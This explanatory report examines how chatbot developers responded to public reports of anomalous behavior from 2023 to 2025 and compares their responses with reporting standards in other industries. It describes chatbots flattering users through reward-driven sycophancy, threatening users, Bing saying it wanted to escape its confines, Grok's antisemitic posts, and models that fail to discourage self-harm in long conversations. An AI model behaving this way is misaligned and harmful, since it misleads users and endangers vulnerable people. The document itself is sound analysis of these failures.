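# How AI developers responded to public reports of anomalous chatbot behavior, 2023–2025

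## How chatbots are changed after release and how developers learn of odd behavior

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the characters on Character.AI, run on large language models. These models learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so they can continue almost any conversation. Between 2023 and 2025, several of these products threatened users, flattered them excessively, praised Hitler, edited photographs to undress people, or kept talking with users who were in danger. Their makers said they had not intended this behavior. In this report, "anomalous behavior" means output that departs from what the developer says it intended, whether or not the developer could have foreseen it.

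In each episode, once the behavior was public, the company had to decide what it could change, how fast, and what it could honestly say about the cause. The answers depended largely on which part of the product the behavior came from.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built on a base model, the network produced by the first stage of training, on general text. The base model determines what the system is able to write, including extremist rhetoric and love letters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the training time of the largest models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It puts the economic limit at roughly nine months, because better chips and methods arrive while a long run is still going. Developers don't replace a base model to fix a chatbot's tone, so they have to respond to a scandal using the one they already have.

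The next stage, post-training, shapes how a chatbot behaves toward users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. Staff first fine-tune the base model on example answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt and each answer receives a set of scores, called reward signals. The training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. One reward signal may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the reply. The developer decides how much each one counts.

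How developers weight different training scores can greatly affect a model's behavior. In a hypothetical example, a developer combines a score for accuracy with one for user approval. A frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and over many rounds of training the model drifts toward flattery even though nobody instructed it to flatter. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI came to suspect that a similar shift was behind the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

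Fixing a model through post-training takes weeks or months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It later retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and compared the August 15, 2025 version with one launched on October 3, seven weeks later. Retraining can change a tendency across all topics and phrasings, but it can also change behavior that developers did not intend to change. A rollback, which replaces a new version with an earlier one, is much faster. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours. Rolling back helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault, and it also removes any improvements the update made.

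The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in plain text, that the software places before the user's first message. Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. A developer can edit this text in minutes, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) when discussing Grok, whose answers seemed to tilt rightward just after xAI rewrote its instructions. Even a short edit can have effects its writer doesn't expect. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to cap the length of answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

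A prompt can counter a trained tendency but cannot remove it. The Decoder (2025) reported that when Grok 4 kept looking up the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering, the company adjusted the prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

Ordinary software around the model fetches search results, stores memories of earlier chats and, in Grok's case, passes along posts from the social network X. The model receives all of this as input along with the user's question, so a software fault can look like a change in the model's character. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that deleted the model's record of its own reasoning at every turn of certain sessions, instead of only once. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive, although the model itself had not changed. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released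 a fix on April 10.

Building a new component takes longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it was researching how ChatGPT could still respond properly when a user mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. Almost nine months later, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it announced "safety summaries," short notes that carry such warning signs into later chats.

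Filters and usage limits work outside the model. A filter uses a classifier, a separate program that scores messages or replies, and blocks any that score above a threshold. Developers can change the threshold quickly, but a strict filter blocks innocent conversations and a loose one lets dangerous ones through. OpenAI acknowledged cases in which dangerous content got through because its classifier underestimated the severity. Usage limits are cruder. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* describes one from Bing Chat's first weeks, in February 2023. A company can also switch off a function. Limiting use or removing a function can stop a harm within hours, but neither fixes the cause, and both restrict people who were using the product harmlessly.

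### What a developer can say about the cause

Explanations are easiest to check when the fault lies in the prompt. Engineers can get good evidence within days through ablation, which means deleting one line, running the same questions again and comparing the answers. xAI used this method to trace Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a few instructions, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Anthropic used it to find a faulty length limit in its prompt.

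Testing the effect of a reward signal requires another training run, so OpenAI was right to hedge its account of the GPT-4o update with "may have" and "likely." A confident explanation in the first days deserves more suspicion than a tentative one. An OpenAI employee initially attributed GPT-4o's flattery to the system message, in a post preserved in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025), but by the end of that week the company was pointing to training.

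Faults can also overlap. Anthropic made three separate changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, each of which affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one vague decline. The company began to investigate in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response before it confirmed the faults. Both accounts can be true, because staff may be unable to reproduce a problem that a customer meets every day.

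### Why tests miss what the public finds

Many tests grade a model's answer to a single question. In real use, conversations continue, and the model's input includes the transcript so far, with its own earlier replies. Microsoft noticed the effects in Bing Chat's first week. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce answers outside "our designed tone," partly because the model at times mirrored the tone of the questions. In August 2025, OpenAI described a more serious case, in which ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

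*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts to measure how conversation length affects chatbot behavior. The researchers took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, had a range of models reply to each user message, and used another model to grade the replies. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user voiced suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate of delusion-linked behavior rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, and fell to 15.6% only with the much later GPT-5.4.

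A test that checks only a chatbot's first reply can miss failures that appear within a few turns. For part of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), researchers collected ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no requirement but a later one did.

Memory has a similar effect, because notes about a user come back as input to new chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without context from those chats. A memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but a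 failure rate of about 30% remained. Memory seems to amplify an existing tendency, by amounts that vary widely between products. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Even if test users behaved exactly like the public, a chatbot could still surprise its developers after release because it handles far more requests than it did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and fail across billions of requests. A reply that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but appears about a thousand times in a billion.

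Test users do not behave exactly like the public. Microsoft admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. At Anthropic, some staff used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Many companies also rely on A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different groups and compare the reactions. These tests mainly record whether people liked what they got, and people can like an answer that is bad for them. In the same post that described Bing's odd replies, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings on its AI-powered answers were thumbs up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied such ratings for Claude, notes a further weakness: each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

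### How reports reach the developer

Users can report odd behavior privately to the company by pressing a thumbs-down button, filling in a feedback form or writing to customer support. Anthropic credited its April 2026 repairs to people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

The company's own monitoring is private too. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such rare events are hard to count. If 70 of 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Privacy rules also limit monitoring.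 Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which hampered its search for three bugs in 2025, according to the company's postmortem (its written account of the failure), quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Anyone can read reports on forums and social media, though a screenshot may leave out the messages that led up to it. Journalists reach a wider audience and attach a name to the report. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his encounter with Bing Chat had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep, according to GeekWire. Lawsuits usually come late but can reveal the most, because complaints are generally public and a court can order a company to hand over internal records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) counts seven suits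 that two legal organizations filed against OpenAI in November 2025. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards.

Outside researchers depend on the messages users are willing to share. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users, whom they reached through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists. Companies publish some records. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is a status page with dated notes on one incident. Anthropic also posts one version of the core system prompt for each current Claude model, but leaves other versions unpublished. The ChatGPT prompts from before and after the first GPT-4o fix became public only because an outsider extracted them.

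A public post or a lawsuit gives outsiders a date by which a company could have known about a problem. They can't see an earlier complaint to customer support until the company or a court discloses it.

### Failing to foresee and failing to respond

Critics can blame a developer for failing to foresee a behavior, or for responding badly once it had notice, meaning that it knew, or had the information to know, that its product might be causing harm. The first charge is often hard to sustain because even careful tests miss a lot, while the second does not require showing that the developer should have foreseen the behavior.

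OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their check of its verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT was using the word 175% more often. Months later, staff found that the main cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal had favored answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to responses outside that personality.

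It is hard to fault anyone for not predicting this, but OpenAI knew about the pattern from November on. It judged the numbers not especially alarming, which was reasonable for mentions of goblins. By the time it found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. That model picked up the same habit, so OpenAI had to suppress it in its programming tool, Codex, with a line in the prompt. The same delay would be very hard to defend if the reward signal had favored encouraging users' delusions.

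Developers can also learn of a problem from a competitor's experience. After Microsoft's post of February 2023, any developer could know that a chatbot may drift from its intended manner in long conversations. Microsoft did not predict that a suicide safeguard would also weaken in long conversations, but its post gave other companies a reason to test for that. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for such a failure in 2025 than it was for Bing.

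## Standards of speed, candor and adequacy from other industries

Between 2023 and 2025, US law mostly let chatbot developers decide when to answer a report of harm and what to say. Makers of cars, household appliances, medicines and medical devices had worked under reporting deadlines for decades. Air accident investigators and software engineers had developed their own ways of writing up failures. Critics can use these older practices to judge whether a developer was late or evasive without relying on hindsight.

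Speed here means how long after the first known report a company acknowledges the problem, reduces the harm and explains what happened. These three times should be measured separately, because a company can switch off a function in an afternoon and still need a month to find out what went wrong. Candor is how fully and accurately a company states what happened, why, what it knew beforehand and what it still does not know. A response is adequate if it stops the harm, reaches the people affected, deals with the cause and prevents a repeat.

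### What starts the clock

US regulators give companies between one day and 30 days to report a dangerous product, but which event starts that period matters more than how long it is.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), car makers must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related." Either the maker or NHTSA can make that determination. A crash, complaint or warranty claim does not start the five-day period. The first report only has to name the maker, identify the vehicles and describe the defect, and the maker can submit the remaining information after confirming it.

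The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods, requires a company to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect which could create a substantial risk of injury, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 days. After that, the Commission assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. In ordinary circumstances, the Commission also allows at most five days for information to pass from an employee who can grasp its importance to the executive responsible for reporting. Weekends and holidays do not count toward any of these limits.

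A company cannot avoid the duty to report by leaving complaints unread, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats it as knowing what it would have learned by checking them with due care. The duty can apply before anyone is hurt, according to the agency's guidance for companies, *Duty To Report Questions*.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives drug makers 15 calendar days from "initial receipt of the information" to report an event that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Serious events include death, hospitalization and lasting disability. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. The rule covers events "whether or not considered drug related," so a company usually can't delay a report while it argues about causation. For an event from a study done after approval, the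 15-day deadline applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

Medical device makers have longer to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives them 30 calendar days after they learn of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it recurred. *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, also in the Code, shortens the limit to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

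Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a company is considered aware of an event, for the 30-day report, as soon as any of its employees is. The company may decline to report if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, reasonably concludes that the device was not involved, but it must keep the grounds for that conclusion on file.

A hypothetical case shows how much the starting point matters. On Monday, March 3, 2025, an employee who handles safety complaints opens an email reporting that the company's product put a user in the hospital. More reports arrive over the spring and summer. On Monday, September 8, a committee decides that the product has a safety-related defect. No real product would fall under all four sets of rules, but the same dates can be applied to each.

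| Product | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The determination of a safety-related defect, on September 8 | 5 working days | September 15 |
| Consumer product | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product is dangerous | 24 hours, after up to 5 working days for the news to travel and 10 to investigate | March 25 |
| Drug | Receipt of the report of a serious, unexpected event, on March 3 | 15 calendar days | March 18 |
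| Medical device | An employee's awareness, on March 3, that the device may have contributed to a serious injury | 30 calendar days | April 2 |

The car maker files 196 days after the email, which is on time as the rule is written. Its deadline runs from the committee's decision, and the company chooses when the committee meets. If the committee puts off its decision until December 8, the deadline moves to December 15. The other three deadlines stay the same because they run from the injured customer's message, whose timing the company can't control.

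In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), a case in the federal district court in Washington, General Motors argued that the law required a manufacturer to give notice only after it had determined that a defect existed. The court did not accept that a manufacturer could escape its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) later set up "early warning" reporting, under which manufacturers send the agency data that could point to a defect before anyone has determined that there is one.

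In 2009, a supplier explained to General Motors how an ignition-switch fault could disable airbags, but GM executives did not agree to report the fault until January 31, 2014, according to Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*. The company filed its first report on February 7, five working days after that decision, but still had to admit in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that it had missed the reporting deadline. It paid a $35 million penalty and agreed not to delay meetings about a recall while it looked for the precise cause or a remedy.

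A chatbot developer's response time is fairly measured from the first credible report of harm that it received, or would have found by checking its complaints with ordinary care. Any delay that outsiders measure from the first public post or lawsuit is therefore a minimum. The developer need not find the cause before acknowledging the problem. As a rough guide, the consumer-product rule allows one day if the evidence is clear and at most 16 working days if it is not.

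These deadlines are for telling a regulator, not the public. CPSC generally has to keep a company's report confidential unless the company consents, the agency files a complaint, the two settle or the agency publishes a safety finding. A developer that posts an acknowledgment within days is therefore doing more for the public than the rules require of a manufacturer of consumer products. But chatbot developers mostly had no agency to report to, and if they did not tell the public, nobody outside the company found out.

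### Candor: accident reports and postmortems

A company that speaks early will often not know the cause. Aviation investigators deal with this by issuing a preliminary report and then a final one. They follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. They generally send the preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, with the data gathered so far, and aim to publish the final report within 12 months. If they can't, they issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing their progress and any safety issues they have found.

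Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The final report keeps factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations in separate parts, so a reader who rejects the analysis can still use the facts. A state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigators what it is doing in response or why it will do nothing.

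A chatbot developer could follow the same order. Within days it can usually say which version misbehaved, when that version was released, roughly how many people used it and what the company has done so far. It can explain the cause later, especially if the cause lies in training.

A developer can't copy the independence of an air crash investigation. A public authority runs that investigation and can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders without the airline's permission. When a chatbot fails, the company that built it holds the logs, runs the tests and decides what to publish, so its report can look just like an accident report and still leave out the most important fact.

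Software engineers write a similar document, called a blameless postmortem, about their own failures. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google engineers described their version in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The team records the effect on users, a timeline, the causes, the steps it took and a list of repairs, each with a named owner. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because engineers who expect punishment leave things out, and the company then repairs the wrong thing.

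Google's engineers listed events that should trigger a postmortem, including data loss, an outage that users notice, an emergency rollback, and a monitoring failure that leaves a human to discover the problem. By these criteria, a chatbot developer should write a postmortem when it withdraws an update or learns of a fault from its users rather than its own monitoring.

"Blameless" refers to individual employees. The method doesn't excuse the company, and in some ways it requires more of the company. If a developer announces that a staff member changed the system prompt without permission, that may be true, but a blameless postmortem also has to explain why one person could make the change, why no reviewer or test caught it, and what now prevents someone else from doing the same.

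Most postmortems stay inside the company. When a developer publishes one, the car and consumer-product rules give outsiders the best test of whether the account is full or selective. A car maker has to give NHTSA a chronology of the main events behind its decision, including warranty claims and field reports "with their dates of receipt." A full report to CPSC starts its chronology with the first information that eventually led to the report. A developer that describes its repair in detail but never says when the first complaint came in has left out the date readers need most.

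A fix also has to cover everything the company says it covers. According to the Justice Department, Toyota assured customers that a floor-mat recall had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration, although the recall left out similar models and didn't address a second problem, sticking pedals. A developer risks overstating its fix in the same way when it finds one bad line in a prompt and announces that it has solved the problem. If it later learns more, it should correct its first account openly. Car makers have five working days to amend certain parts of a filed report, including which vehicles are affected and how many.

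Silent repairs are a problem specific to products that a company can change remotely. An AI developer can edit a system prompt overnight without telling anyone, and users who noticed the old behavior can no longer reproduce it. Medical device makers, by contrast, generally have to tell the FDA when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of corrections and removals*.

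### Adequacy: recalls and warnings

FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a way of "removing or correcting" products that break the law, so repairing a device without sending it back can count. The closest equivalents for a chatbot are a rollback, a new prompt or a disabled function.

Chatbot developers can deliver a correction much more easily than car makers can. Car owners have to bring their vehicles in for repair, and many don't. For that reason, NHTSA tracks completion rates, or how many defective vehicles makers actually fix, according to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. A developer that changes the model on its own servers reaches nearly every user at once, so it has less excuse for a slow correction.

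Replacing the model only changes future answers. Someone who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice in April may still be off it after the rollback in May, and someone whom an older version convinced of a conspiracy theory may still believe it. The correction doesn't help these users unless the company also tells them that the earlier answers were unreliable.

Under federal regulations, a company's corrective action plan for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) describes the hazard, how the company will notify the public and which groups will receive the notice. Where appropriate, it includes instructions for using the product safely until the repair is ready. It also gives the specific cause "if known," the correction and the steps the company will take to prevent a recurrence. A company can therefore offer a complete plan while the cause is still uncertain. The plan is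 not legally binding, but the Commission can seek broader action if it doesn't protect the public.

The best-known example of a swift recall is Tylenol. Starting on September 29, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, first recalled the batches involved. On October 5 it recalled Tylenol capsules nationwide, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. It warned the public not to take the capsules and offered to exchange them for tablets. In November it announced that the capsules would return in packages with three tamper-resistant seals.

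The company acted when no one knew who had committed the murders, and prosecutors never charged anyone with them. It also widened the recall beyond the batches known to be poisoned. Waiting for proof that other bottles were dangerous would have risked more deaths.

In February 1986, a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a bottle with the safety seals Johnson & Johnson had introduced in 1982. The company then stopped selling over-the-counter medicines in capsules. The seals were a reasonable remedy, but they did not prevent another death. Only later events can show whether a fix prevents a recurrence, so any judgment of its adequacy in the first week is provisional.

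Tylenol is also a favorable example for anyone arguing that openness benefits companies. Johnson & Johnson was the victim of a crime, so it could speak freely without admitting a mistake, and its customers could switch from capsules to tablets. A developer whose training choices made a chatbot dangerous has much more to lose by explaining what happened, and some of its users may be attached to the version it needs to withdraw.

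Tort law, which governs claims for injuries, gives a more modest standard than a nationwide recall. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions have to hold together:

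- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This duty can arise even if the product was not defective when it was sold. The second and third conditions defeat many claims about old machinery, because the manufacturer doesn't know who owns a 30-year-old lathe. Chatbot developers can reach their users much more easily, since many users have accounts and email addresses and the product itself can display a message. In most cases, the open questions are when the company should have known about the risk and how serious it was.

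The third condition may still be hard to meet in the most serious cases. A notice that ChatGPT or a companion chatbot can reinforce delusions may do little for a user who is already deluded. Sometimes a warning would have to reach a parent or another trusted person instead, which raises difficult privacy questions.

Section 11 is more lenient, making a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller started one voluntarily and then carried it out carelessly. Tort law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to warn users than to withdraw a model.

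### Does admitting fault invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers often advise saying as little as possible after an accident because, in a US court, the other side can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. A postmortem that says "we ignored a warning from our testers" would greatly help a plaintiff.

Reporting rules in other industries partly address the worry that reporting a problem means admitting fault. A company that reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can deny that its product is defective. Drug and device makers can likewise deny that their reports are an admission that the product caused the harm. So a developer could acknowledge a report of harm, and say that it was investigating, without conceding that its chatbot was to blame.

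Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault.

The rule doesn't always keep later fixes out of evidence. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in May, the developer retrains it in June, and it harms a second user in July. The second user can try to use the retraining to prove negligence, because it came before the July injury. The first user can't, but may introduce it for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict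 liability claims, which don't require proof of negligence.

Rule 407 also covers only remedial measures, not explanations. Several federal courts have admitted analyses that a company carried out after an accident, reasoning that investigating a failure is different from repairing it. Cautious lawyers are therefore right that a developer is on safer legal ground when it fixes a model than when it publishes a frank account of why the model failed.

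The best-known evidence on whether candor costs money overall comes from hospitals. The University of Michigan Health System began to change its policy in 2001 and had the new program fully in place by 2003. Staff looked for medical errors, investigated them and told patients what they had found. The hospital apologized and offered compensation when it was at fault, but defended itself when it believed the care had been reasonable.

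*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the program began, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters (about 36%), and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (about 65%). The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and monthly liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by more than half.

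These are large effects, but the study had no comparison group of similar hospitals. The researchers noted that malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the program. The safest reading is that a hospital disclosed its errors systematically for several years and did not face the feared surge in lawsuits.

Most US states have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that patients who heard an apology would be less likely to sue. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used eight years of claims from a national insurer, covering 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, to compare doctors' experience with and without such laws. The laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors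 who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

One explanation is that an apology can tell patients about an error they would never have noticed. A missed diagnosis may be harder to notice than a surgical mistake, which is often obvious. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence.

The two studies tested different things, so their findings are compatible. Michigan combined disclosure with investigation and an offer of money. An apology law protects only what the doctor says, and many of these laws cover expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Together, the studies suggest that openness costs a company less when it also makes amends, and that apologies alone may lead to more claims.

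How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. A hospital talks to one patient at a time about one event, whereas a developer's postmortem may tell thousands of people at once that they might have a legal claim. Silence may be cheaper for some developers, but if that is because injured people never learn what happened to them, the savings explain why a company might stay quiet but are a poor argument for doing so.

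### Where the comparisons strain

The borrowed standards fit some chatbot failures better than others, partly because nobody has agreed on what a chatbot defect is. CPSC's definition of a defect is broad, and its examples help up to a point. A garage fan that fails to clear carbon monoxide is defective even if no one knows why it fails, because people rely on it. A kite made of electrically conductive material is also defective, even though the material adds to its beauty. A knife is not defective for being sharp, because it has to be sharp to be useful.

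A chatbot's warmth could be a design defect, like a kite's electrically conductive material, or necessary to the product, like a knife's sharp blade. It draws people in and helps many of them, but it may also keep a vulnerable user talking for hours. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) weighs a product's usefulness against how severe the risk is, how obvious it is and who faces it. Reasonable people would weigh these factors differently for a homework helper and for a companion chatbot used by teenagers.

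Under the consumer rules, a product can be defective even if the company made it exactly as designed. A chatbot trained to please its users, for example, might be dangerous because it does so. Anomalous behavior is therefore a different category from a defect, and it can be harmless, as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins were.

Chatbot outputs also vary. Investigators can remove a faulty ignition switch from a car and test it repeatedly, but a chatbot may answer the same question safely 99 times and dangerously once. If a developer can't reproduce the output in a screenshot, the screenshot may still be real. Even a real screenshot doesn't show how often the behavior occurs.

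Drug regulation handles this kind of variation best, since a medicine can also harm one patient and not another. But the drug rule would not work well if regulators applied it literally. If a chatbot had 100 million users who died by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the US average, about 270 of them would die in a typical week whatever the chatbot did. Reporting every such death, whether or not the chatbot was involved, would make the important cases hard to find, and the developer wouldn't hear of most of the deaths anyway.

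The device rule is a better model because it requires some information suggesting that the product may have contributed to the harm. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm would meet that test, as would a credible family complaint describing one, but the mere fact that someone who died had an account would not.

Many of the episodes that embarrassed developers involved no physical injury. The rules for cars, appliances and medicines are little help when a chatbot praises Hitler or insults a journalist. The postmortem is a better guide in such cases, because engineers write one for any serious failure that users notice, whether or not it injured someone.

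Finally, most of these comparisons have no legal force, because general-purpose chatbots did not clearly fall under any of the four reporting systems. A developer that took longer than 24 hours or 15 days usually broke no reporting law, though the delay is still evidence of how it behaved. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to do so within 72 hours. Both laws are aimed mainly at catastrophic risks and came too late for most of the episodes here.

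### The checklist

- Speed: When did the first credible report reach the company, or when would ordinary care have turned it up? How long did the company then take to acknowledge the problem, to reduce the harm and to explain the cause? For a risk of death or serious injury, an acknowledgment within a day of clear evidence is prompt, and one that takes more than 16 working days from the first report is late.
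- Candor: Did the company publish a dated chronology that includes the warnings it had before the public did? Did it separate what it knew from what it suspected, and openly correct anything it got wrong? Did it disclose its repairs?
- Adequacy: Did the company stop the harm without waiting to learn the cause? Did it warn the people already affected? Did it deal with the cause, and did the same failure come back?

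## Microsoft and the hostile replies of Bing Chat, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March, and could search the web before answering. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or told them it loved them. Microsoft offered an explanation eight days after the launch and restricted the chatbot two days later.

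Microsoft responded quickly after the launch, but a user in India had complained to the company about the same kind of hostile reply in November 2022. Microsoft later denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India that year, then confirmed that it had.

### From the launch to the cap

In one early exchange, a Washington Post reporter asked Bing several questions and then mentioned being a journalist. Bing replied that it felt "betrayed and angry," according to Prakash (2023) in Fortune. The programmer Simon Willison collected such replies on a page that had more than a million visitors, by his count in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). The page's title quoted one of the replies: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first."

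On February 15, Microsoft briefly acknowledged the odd replies in a blog post about its first week of testing. The next day, the New York Times published the most famous transcript, Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him and that he was "not happily married."

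On February 17, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. It announced the limits in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. Willison noticed that, at about the same time, Microsoft added filters that cut a conversation short when a user encouraged Bing to talk about its opinions or feelings. Microsoft did not mention the filters in the post.

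Many users disliked the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it after four days. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to bring back longer chats. Microsoft executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter, and Digital Trends (2023) and Neowin (2023) reported them.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
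|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
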